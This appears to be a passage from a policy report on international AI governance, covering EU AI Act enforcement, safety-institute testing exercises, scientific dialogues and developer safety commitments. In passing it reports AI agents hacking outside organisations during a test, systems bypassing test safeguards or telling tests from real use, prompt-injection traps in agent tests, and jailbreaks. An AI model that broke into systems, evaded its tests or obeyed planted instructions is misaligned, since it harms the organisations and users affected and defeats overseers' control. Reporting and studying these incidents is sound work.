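DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU threshold. Yet it competed with OpenAI's leading general models of 2024, while GPT-4, from 2023, exceeds the threshold at roughly 2 × 10²⁵. A compute threshold is easy to check, but it favours developers who train efficiently, as Chinese developers have had to do because they have fewer chips. The European Commission can correct for this by designating a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or number of users justify it.

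A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. It then has four further duties:

1. Test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce the systemic risks.
3. Report serious incidents without undue delay.
4. Protect the model against theft and tampering.

Open-weight models have no exemption from these.

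#### The code of practice

The Act does not explain how much testing is enough, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is an accepted way to show compliance with the law, and a company that does not sign must show compliance in some other way.

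OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were among the first to sign. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included most of the leading American companies but no Chinese developers, so the code's initial participation was almost the reverse of the World AI Cooperation Organization's.

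The safety chapter contains the kind of detail that the US–China incident channel lacks. It gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. American and Chinese negotiators could borrow these deadlines, although two days would be slow for a fast-moving attack.

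#### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone under these rules. It gained that power on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out the AI Office's four main powers.

| Article of the Act | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and obtain access to it |
| 93 | Order the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it |
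| 101 | Impose fines |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with €30 billion in turnover could be fined up to €900 million.

Three weeks later, on 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, says he found the regulators "very cooperative" during the first year but thinks they now expect companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

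In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, had already complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post, and he wanted the AI Office to be more active.

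The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is enough to investigate a few incidents thoroughly, but probably not to test every new model from dozens of American and Chinese developers.

The EU has also delayed parts of the Act. A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, by 16 months to December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, are delayed until August 2028. But the enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on schedule.

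#### What the Act cannot reach

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents now under investigation, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. But the Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that may arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The exemption seems more likely to apply to the unreleased research model in that test than to any model that European customers could already buy.

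If the exemption is accepted, any developer could train a very capable model and use it internally for months with no obligations to the EU, including the Act's safety duties, until it started selling the model. For some accidents, that may be the most dangerous period. The Act's preamble already suggests that purely internal use generally doesn't count as putting a model on the market, as long as the use is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights.

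Military and national security uses are also exempt, so the Act does not affect the understanding about military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen.

If a developer were ordered to withdraw an open-weight model, people could keep using the copies they had already downloaded. Fines are hard to collect from a company with no European office or assets. The Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but open-weight developers need one only if their model carries systemic risk.

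### Middle powers

The Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents led other governments to call for further action. On 21 September 2026, Norway and Finland published an appeal that mentions AI systems bypassing the safeguards on their tests (President of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its first supporters were the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they want mandatory testing of frontier models and raise the possibility of an international oversight body. By 20 November, 32 countries had signed.

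Mandatory testing is a stronger demand than anything in the Paris Call, which companies also had to agree to. But a joint appeal does not bind even the governments that sign it. Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that accepting the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of access to markets, which could give such texts some force.

The G7 group of rich democracies is one possible place to organise this because it includes Japan, Britain, Canada and three EU countries, though the United States is also a member. At its summit in France in June 2026, leaders lunched with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI, and the talks covered sharing incident reports. The G7 already has a voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process, under which companies publish reports on how they manage risks. Ministers had updated it in May, but Tanner and colleagues found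 no reference to it in the leaders' texts.

Smaller groups of countries avoid an American veto. Britain and Norway, for example, agreed in November to work together on computing power, AI security and international governance (UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should lead more of this cooperation. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues more generally that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that a group of them can keep some freedom of choice. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the Astralis Foundation, a philanthropy, offered about $10 million for work on the subject and suggested that middle powers could supply independent testers and neutral parties to verify an agreement.

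#### The leverage they hold

| Lever | Who holds it | Possible demand | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | The EU, Britain, Japan, India | Safety reports and outside tests before a model goes on sale | Has little effect on models that stay inside a company |
| Chip-making equipment | The Netherlands, Japan | Limits on the growth of compute | Would hurt their own companies and provoke retaliation |
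| Electricity and sites | Norway, Canada, the Gulf states | Inspection of data centres they host | Developers can build elsewhere |
| Testing skill | Britain and a few others | Early access to models | Depends on the developer's consent |

Control over market access has the best record of changing how AI companies behave. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. OpenAI restored service about four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their personal data in training.

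The same authority had less success with DeepSeek in January 2025. The Chinese company said that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights. A threat to close the market works best on developers that want paying customers there, which for now describes the American companies better than the Chinese ones.

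A developer will usually accept a condition for selling in a market if meeting it costs less than the sales it would otherwise lose. In a market the size of the EU, developers would probably accept requirements for safety reports, outside tests and incident notices, and the list of companies that signed the code of practice supports this. They might not accept a demand to delay a major model by a year. In 2024, Meta withheld a new open-weight model from the EU because it considered the rules unpredictable, and European developers had to do without it.

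Countries that bargain together would be harder for AI developers to abandon. If Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and India adopted the EU's deadlines for reporting incidents, for instance, a developer could not easily leave all those markets at once, and it would need only one reporting system. Their governments would also learn of accidents that the US and Chinese governments might prefer to keep between themselves.

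#### Would this change the race itself?

Conditions of sale do not affect how quickly developers train new models, or what they do with them before release. Restricting the supply of chip-making equipment could. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential tools and materials. Without these machines, tools and materials, the supply of AI chips would gradually stop growing.

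Under American pressure, the Netherlands has barred ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019. Using such a ban against American developers would be far riskier, because ASML relies on American parts that Washington could restrict, and the Netherlands depends on the United States for its defence. The Netherlands also joined the American-led supply-chain pact, Pax Silica, in June 2026, along with Germany and the EU. An embargo would also work slowly, because factories could keep producing chips with the machines they already have.

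Trump has shown he is willing to retaliate over much less. In August 2025 he threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. A coalition would have to stay united while he offered its members separate deals.

Sceptics think the idea overestimates what middle powers can do. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Newman (2026) doubts that governments are the right players to watch, because private firms are writing the rules. The title refers to Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, a leading advocate of cooperation among middle powers.

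Europeans also disagree about whether closer ties with American developers would create leverage or destroy it. The policy writer Anton Leicht sees potential leverage in Europe's industrial data and engineering skill, which American developers lack. The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) replies in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that building European industry around American models would lead to further capture. Her objection is strongest if a factory can use only one developer's model, since a factory that can switch between several, including open-weight ones, keeps some bargaining power. But a ready supply of Chinese open-weight models makes it easier for a government to resist American companies and harder to insist on safeguards.

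Supplying electricity gives a country only modest influence, because developers can choose among many countries that want their data centres. A host government could still make inspection a condition of its permits, and would be well placed to know how much computing a site does. Testing skill may be more useful than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. OpenAI gave AISI early access to GPT-6.2 Astra although no law required it to, presumably because it wanted good testers and a credible result. AISI's finding that the model could break into a well-defended network gave every other government a reason to strengthen its own defences.

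## How do safety testers and scientists work together across borders?

Government testers in nine countries and the European Union compare their methods through an international network, and scientists from a wider group of countries, including China, write a shared report on AI's risks. American and Chinese experts also meet in unofficial talks, some of which began years before the 2026 dialogue. This work has improved testing methods and produced some agreement about the facts, but the United States and China still have no test whose result both have promised to accept.

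### The network of testing institutes

An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed body that tests models and studies their risks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

The word "safety" has since disappeared from the names of the British institute, the American one and the network itself. Britain was first, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. The institute also gained a team for criminal misuse, and according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to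 defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. These changes narrowed the institute's subject but probably did not harm its work on frontier risk, since the cyber tests that made it prominent in 2026 fit the new mission.

The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mission covered "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and foreign influence through "adversaries' AI systems", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). That September the center published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones, and Lutnick used it to warn against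 relying on foreign AI. The findings may well have been right, but a body that tests Chinese models partly to show their faults will have trouble persuading Beijing that it is a neutral partner.

By late 2026 the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that politics could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think being closer to Trump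 could bring it more attention and money.

The network took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States is still a member, but its testers did not take part in the network's largest joint exercise. They contributed indirectly, because the other countries used American software to run some of the cyber tests.

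### China's association

China has never belonged to the network. It launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* reports that the association describes itself as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar bodies abroad. Its Chinese name, unlike the English one, puts development before safety and calls the body a research network.

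CnAISDA is more accurately called a network, because it links several existing institutions, of which Tsinghua University is one of the most prominent. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* had already identified most of them as doing similar work to the American and British institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace CnAISDA to leading Chinese experts and expect it to face substantial obstacles at home.

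A state testing agency has its own testers and budget, and a government that expects to use the results. Britain's AISI, for example, studies unreleased models under agreements with their developers and now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. CnAISDA, by contrast, has mostly represented Chinese experts to foreigners. Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance (AIIG) describes a CnAISDA workshop with more than 70 participants, including conference delegates from the United States and Britain. Such a meeting helps people make contacts, but it can't establish whether a new model from Moonshot AI can help build a weapon.

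China's government oversees AI through other bodies. The Cyberspace Administration requires developers to pass a security assessment before they offer many public AI services. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that in July 2026 the authorities were also building a national safety benchmark, a standard set of tests. The concerns Chen mentions, such as data leaks and false answers, are more ordinary than the ones that AISI studies. To compare methods with people who can influence Chinese rules, American testers would therefore have to meet these officials as well as CnAISDA's professors.

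CnAISDA may also lose its role abroad. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that China's new World AI Cooperation Organization will replace CnAISDA as Beijing's main body for international work on AI safety. China would then have a more official representative, but its agenda would be much broader than testing.

### Can two institutes get the same result?

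The network has run three joint testing exercises. Members designed them mainly to improve their testing methods, so they used public test questions and did not try to decide whether any model was safe to release.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta | 14 in one part | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge |
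| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both open-weight | 10 | Refusing harmful requests |
| July 2025 | Six unnamed models, including two that only judged the others' work | 9 in one part | Fraud, leaks of private information, hacking puzzles |

In the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers gave the same model the same two sets of questions and compared their scores. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists the scores in full.

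| Test | United States | Britain | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, % correct | 96.4 | 94.8 | 89.9, later 96.2 |
| Reading comprehension, score out of 100 | 82.7 | 73.3 | 77.5 |

The gap in mathematics arose because the institutes had extracted the model's answers differently and allowed it different amounts of text. They discovered this by sharing their code and reading each other's transcripts. Once they fixed it, Singapore's score for the same model rose by more than six points.

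The gap in reading comprehension was more troublesome because nobody had made a mistake. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the British and Singaporean testers gave it basic instructions. Testers use the word "elicitation" for the effort to get a model to show what it can do. A low score can mean the model lacks an ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to find it. The second possibility matters a great deal for dangerous abilities, because a determined criminal may try harder than a government laboratory did.

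#### Tests across languages

In the second exercise, Singapore ran both models on its own testing platform, and other institutes checked the answers in their languages. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* lists the languages, including Cantonese and Telugu, and five kinds of request, including those about violent crime and privacy breaches. The exercise could show whether a model's safeguards worked as well in Korean as in English, but not whether a second institute would have got the same result.

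*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises this division of labour as an "extractive collaboration". Kenya's institute judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. It did not choose the models, define what counted as harm or repeat the test, and no record shows that it had a right to do so. The term is a little harsh, because Singapore's arrangement let a small institute contribute something the others lacked, but a country that only judges the results of another country's test cannot easily challenge them.

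#### Tests of agents

The third exercise tested agents, models that can use software tools to carry out tasks. Testers gave each agent 156 tasks per language, with simulated tools so that it could do no real harm. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stronger agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the weaker one about 23%. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use its tools. The results also came from a single run of each model in each language.

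Checking thousands of transcripts by hand is slow, so the institutes used two other models to mark the agents' work and compared the marks with those of human reviewers. Depending on the language, one model's marks differed from the reviewers' on 15% to 36% of the tasks, and the other's on 23% to 41%. In one case an agent had to move money from stolen accounts, and the models classified the request as harmless. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

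British, Australian and EU testers ran the hacking part with the same starting settings, then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Models solved almost no extra puzzles when the limit on the text they could use was doubled from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million. Chance mattered more than these settings. On 45 of the 79 puzzles in one set, the same model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so two institutes that each ran a puzzle only once could easily have reported opposite results.

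The written accounts of the exercise disagree about which model got worse when the testers increased the randomness of its output. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did and Model F was unaffected, while UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, reports the reverse. The discrepancy is probably a slip, but anyone repeating the test would need to know which account is right.

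### Why comparable tests come before common limits

Suppose governments had agreed to restrict any model that scored above 80 on the reading test. Llama 3.1 would have exceeded the limit in the American laboratory but not in the other two. The developer would want the British score to count, and a rival government would want the American one. If testing methods differ, agreeing on a limit does not settle whether a model may be released, and each side can accuse the other of choosing a method to get the result it wants.

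A workable limit would therefore have to specify much more than a score:

- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards are on
- the tasks and the tools the model may use
- how hard the testers must try to bring out the ability
- how many attempts the model gets, and who marks them

In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on some of these points. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers the choice of tests, the settings and scoring rules that make results comparable, and how much effort testers should put into elicitation. It is advice for outside evaluators. The members plan to work on agents next. This work is slow compared with progress in the models, which went from failing AISI's hardest cyber test to passing it every time within a few months.

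That test also suggests that governments can act before they agree perfectly on methods. A ten-point gap between laboratories' results would not have hidden a change from always failing to always succeeding. Governments could start with rough warning levels for such jumps and set finer limits later, but they would still have to agree on which network the model attacks and how much help it gets.

Bessent's plan for the United States and China to compare how they test models would start well behind this point, because no Chinese institute has taken part in the network's exercises. Chinese testers could have joined the first two with little risk to secrecy, since both used open-weight models that anyone can download and the first used only public questions. The network even tested models in Mandarin without an institute from China. Repeating the 2024 exercise with a Chinese team, perhaps using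 one American and one Chinese open-weight model, would be an inexpensive way to begin.

### The International AI Safety Report

Tests cover particular models under particular conditions, while the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, aims to draw conclusions from the research as a whole. Independent experts write the report, and Britain's AISI provides the secretariat. More than 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, nominate members of an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to do with the comments.

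At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the main summary line by line. This makes it awkward for a government to reject the findings later, but it is slow and lets any delegation dispute a sentence. Bengio's writers can work faster and describe a risk that a government would prefer to play down, although no government has promised to accept what they write.

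The second edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, with contributions from more than 100 experts. They largely agreed on the current state of AI. Models were improving quickly but unevenly, solving very difficult mathematics problems while failing at some simple tasks. Safeguards were getting better but could still be defeated. Testing before release had become harder, partly because some models could tell a test from real use.

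The experts disagreed much more about the future, including how quickly progress would continue and how many jobs AI would replace. Their widest disagreement was perhaps over loss of control, which some considered implausible and others thought likely enough to be a serious danger. The report faithfully sets out this range of views without averaging them, but a minister deciding whether to restrict a model can find support in it for either answer.

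The 2026 edition judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control that people had no clear way to recover from. The Hugging Face intrusion five months later does not refute this, since OpenAI regained control of its agents, but it shows how quickly a yearly report can become outdated. Bengio's team had already published two shorter updates in late 2025 because yearly reports were too infrequent to keep up.

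Chinese experts have taken part in the scientific report from the start, and China supported the second edition. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second. It is a member of the testing network, which does not include China.

### Unofficial talks between scientists

The best-known series of Track 2 talks on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together senior researchers such as Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Each of the first four meetings ended with a public statement.

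| Meeting | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | National safety authorities should report incidents to each other and plan for emergencies |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should show that a system is safe before they deploy it, and governments should agree on red lines they can verify |

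The Beijing statement, the most specific, said that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about any of these abilities. If the line on cyberattacks concerns what a model can do, AISI's results suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra has already crossed it or come very close. The signatories could not prevent that because none of them controlled a developer's decisions.

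The older dialogue, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, deals with AI and national security. It began in 2019 and continued through the worst years of US–China relations, when officials barely discussed AI. Its participants, who include former officials and military experts, have worked on a shared glossary and rules for military AI. Two governments that use different names for the same technology will need a glossary before they can write instructions for an incident channel.

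The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came from an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They divided safety research into three areas: assessing the risks of a system, building it so that it behaves reliably, and keeping control of it once people are using it. They also argued that competitors can share some of this work without losing an advantage, as aircraft manufacturers share lessons about accidents. The document provides no funding and sets no deadlines, so its value depends on whether laboratories and funders follow it.

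#### Did any of these ideas reach an official text?

The strongest candidate for an official commitment that came out of unofficial talks is Biden and Xi's promise in Lima to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The professors and retired officials in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had discussed limits on AI in nuclear command before the two presidents met, and may have supplied the idea.

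The dates fit at least as well with influence running the other way, from government to the dialogue. Colin Kahl was in charge of policy at the Pentagon when the United States made a similar commitment in 2022, and he joined the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue after leaving office. American participants may therefore have taken a government position into the talks. The dialogue may have made the sentence familiar to Chinese experts and shown American officials that Beijing could accept it. That would be a real contribution, but no public record proves that it happened.

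The incident channel is weaker evidence that the scientists influenced governments. The Venice statement called for governments to report incidents to each other two years before Bessent and He Lifeng discussed the subject. But hotlines and accident notices are old ideas, and neither government has credited the scientists. No official AI text can be traced directly to an unofficial dialogue.

This kind of influence is hard to trace, partly because the same people take part in several forums. Yao and Xue Lan, another Tsinghua professor, are leading figures in CnAISDA and have taken part in IDAIS. Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Familiarity helps people speak frankly, but the overlap also means that agreement in one forum does not independently confirm agreement in another.

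### Which research can rivals share?

American critics of cooperation worry that a Chinese partner will learn how to build better models or weapons. Bucknall and colleagues take up this worry in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They consider four areas of safety research and ask how far work in each could do four kinds of damage:

- advance dangerous abilities everywhere
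- help the rival catch up
- reveal sensitive information
- give the rival an opportunity for sabotage

They find that shared protocols and ways of checking compliance are among the more suitable subjects.

A protocol for recording tests is safe to share. It might require every institute to save the model's full output, note the settings and repeat each task ten times. A Chinese developer that adopted it would produce more trustworthy results without making its models stronger. The American and British testers who found the errors in their mathematics scores also revealed no secrets, since anyone could download both the model and the questions.

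Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are much riskier to share, and Bucknall and colleagues single them out as involving national security information. A good biological test covers the steps in making a pathogen where an amateur would get stuck, and testers need the correct answers to mark it. Sharing the test could therefore show another government, or anyone who stole the file, which obstacles American experts consider most important and how to get past them. A developer could also train its model on the known questions, which would ruin the test.

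Canada's safety institute made a similar distinction in 2026. In an article that UK AISI summarises, it argued that evaluators should disclose what a test is for and how it works, but withhold dangerous weapons and cyber data and details of how to defeat safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander appear to go further, since they want American and Chinese experts to discuss biological, chemical and nuclear risks. The positions are compatible if the experts compare procedures and broad conclusions without exchanging the test questions. Each side could report, for instance, that a model gave a trained biologist substantial help, and say how many people took part in the test and for how long.

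Research that makes models more obedient is harder to classify. In the early 2020s, safety researchers helped develop a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. It made models less likely to produce harmful text. It also made them far more useful, which helped ChatGPT succeed. A Chinese laboratory that received a better version of such a method today would gain a safer and more competitive product. Refusing to share it would protect an American company's lead but leave more unreliable models in use.

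Much of this research is already public, so a rival can read it without any agreement. Formal cooperation mostly adds access to unpublished material, such as failed experiments, internal test results and accounts of near misses. This material is often the most useful for preventing an accident, and most of it belongs to the developers.

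## What can AI developers coordinate among themselves?

AI developers can promise to follow similar safety procedures, warn each other about attacks, and tell a government about dangerous discoveries. They have done all three, mostly in separate American and Chinese groups. They have not agreed to slow down together, although the heads of four leading American developers spoke in favour of the idea in September 2026. Such a deal would probably break competition law, and without Chinese developers it would provide months of extra time at most.

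### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit; MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI did not sign.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to explain:

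1. how the company assesses severe risks, before release and where appropriate during training
2. the threshold at which a risk would be intolerable without safeguards
3. the safeguards that would keep the risk below that threshold
4. what the company would do if the safeguards were not enough

In the extreme case, the signatories promised not to develop or release a model at all. But each company sets its own risk threshold, so two developers with equally dangerous models could both keep the promise even if one released its model and the other did not.

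The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report counted twelve companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework during 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Most companies had not specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, although doing so was a central part of what they promised in Seoul. None of the graded frameworks came from a Chinese company.

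Companies have also disagreed with outsiders about what the promises require. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them. The commitments don't appoint anyone to judge compliance, so nobody could settle the dispute.

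Some developers have since made their strictest promises depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping would not help anyone while less careful competitors carried on.

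The frameworks are nevertheless no longer purely voluntary. A California law passed in September 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish one, and the EU's code of practice asks for something similar. Companies had already shown they could write such documents, which probably made it easier for legislators to require them.

### Promises and tests in China

Seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI safety commitments in December 2024, through an industry alliance with close links to the government. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu AI, so this list covers many more of China's frontier developers than the Seoul list. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on frontier AI safety.

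The American and Chinese lists have much in common. The main difference is that the Chinese list does not include a commitment to name a threshold at which a company would stop. It also has no deadline for publishing anything, so outsiders can hardly tell whether a signatory has complied.

Chinese developers have published relatively little about dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu AI and DeepSeek an F in its safety index, while the best grade, Anthropic's, was a C+. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, which may put Chinese firms at a disadvantage because they deal directly with regulators and have less reason to explain themselves in public.

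The most detailed Chinese work comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets yellow lines (early warnings) and red lines for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models and found that none had crossed a red line. Most had passed the yellow line for manipulating people, but none had reached the yellow line for cyberattacks. Such a finding can go out of date quickly, as Britain's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows.

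DeepSeek was unusually frank about the risks of its R1 model in a paper *Nature* published in September 2025. It acknowledged that users could trick R1 into producing dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning ability could make those plans more workable. DeepSeek had released R1's weights eight months earlier, and the paper added that anyone could weaken a public model's safeguards by training it further.

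### The Frontier Model Forum

American developers share sensitive information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models and ways to defeat their safeguards
- attempts by criminals or states to misuse a model
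- new abilities that could threaten public safety

Suppose Anthropic notices that someone has found a prompt that makes Claude give instructions for growing a pathogen. It can send the prompt to the other members, who can test it on their own models and block it before the same person tries it on them. Banks have shared warnings about cyberattacks similarly since 1999. The arrangement works because every member expects to receive useful warnings as well as give them, and because a warning about a user reveals little about how a company builds its models.

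Companies find it harder to warn others about their own failures, for much the same reasons that might keep a government from using the incident channel. The Forum's exchanges are confidential, so outsiders do not know whether OpenAI warned other developers after its agents caused an outage on 4 July 2026.

The Forum has no Chinese members, and one of its newer uses makes Chinese developers unlikely to join. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using it to share evidence about Chinese firms that trained models on the output of American models.

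### What the law allows

#### Competition law

American antitrust law generally lets rivals exchange warnings about attackers, because customers lose nothing. An agreement to delay products or limit improvements is legally riskier, because courts usually treat a deal between competitors to restrict what they supply as illegal, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to keep the public safe. European law can also apply to agreements about technical progress. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

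The first serious talk of a slowdown was followed within a week by an antitrust lawsuit. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging developers to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company publicly agreed the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on 18 September. They argue that the companies had made an illegal agreement and that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less.

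The evidence of an agreement looks thin, since it consists largely of public statements made on one day. But the case could discourage executives from discussing a real agreement. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that developers did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work.

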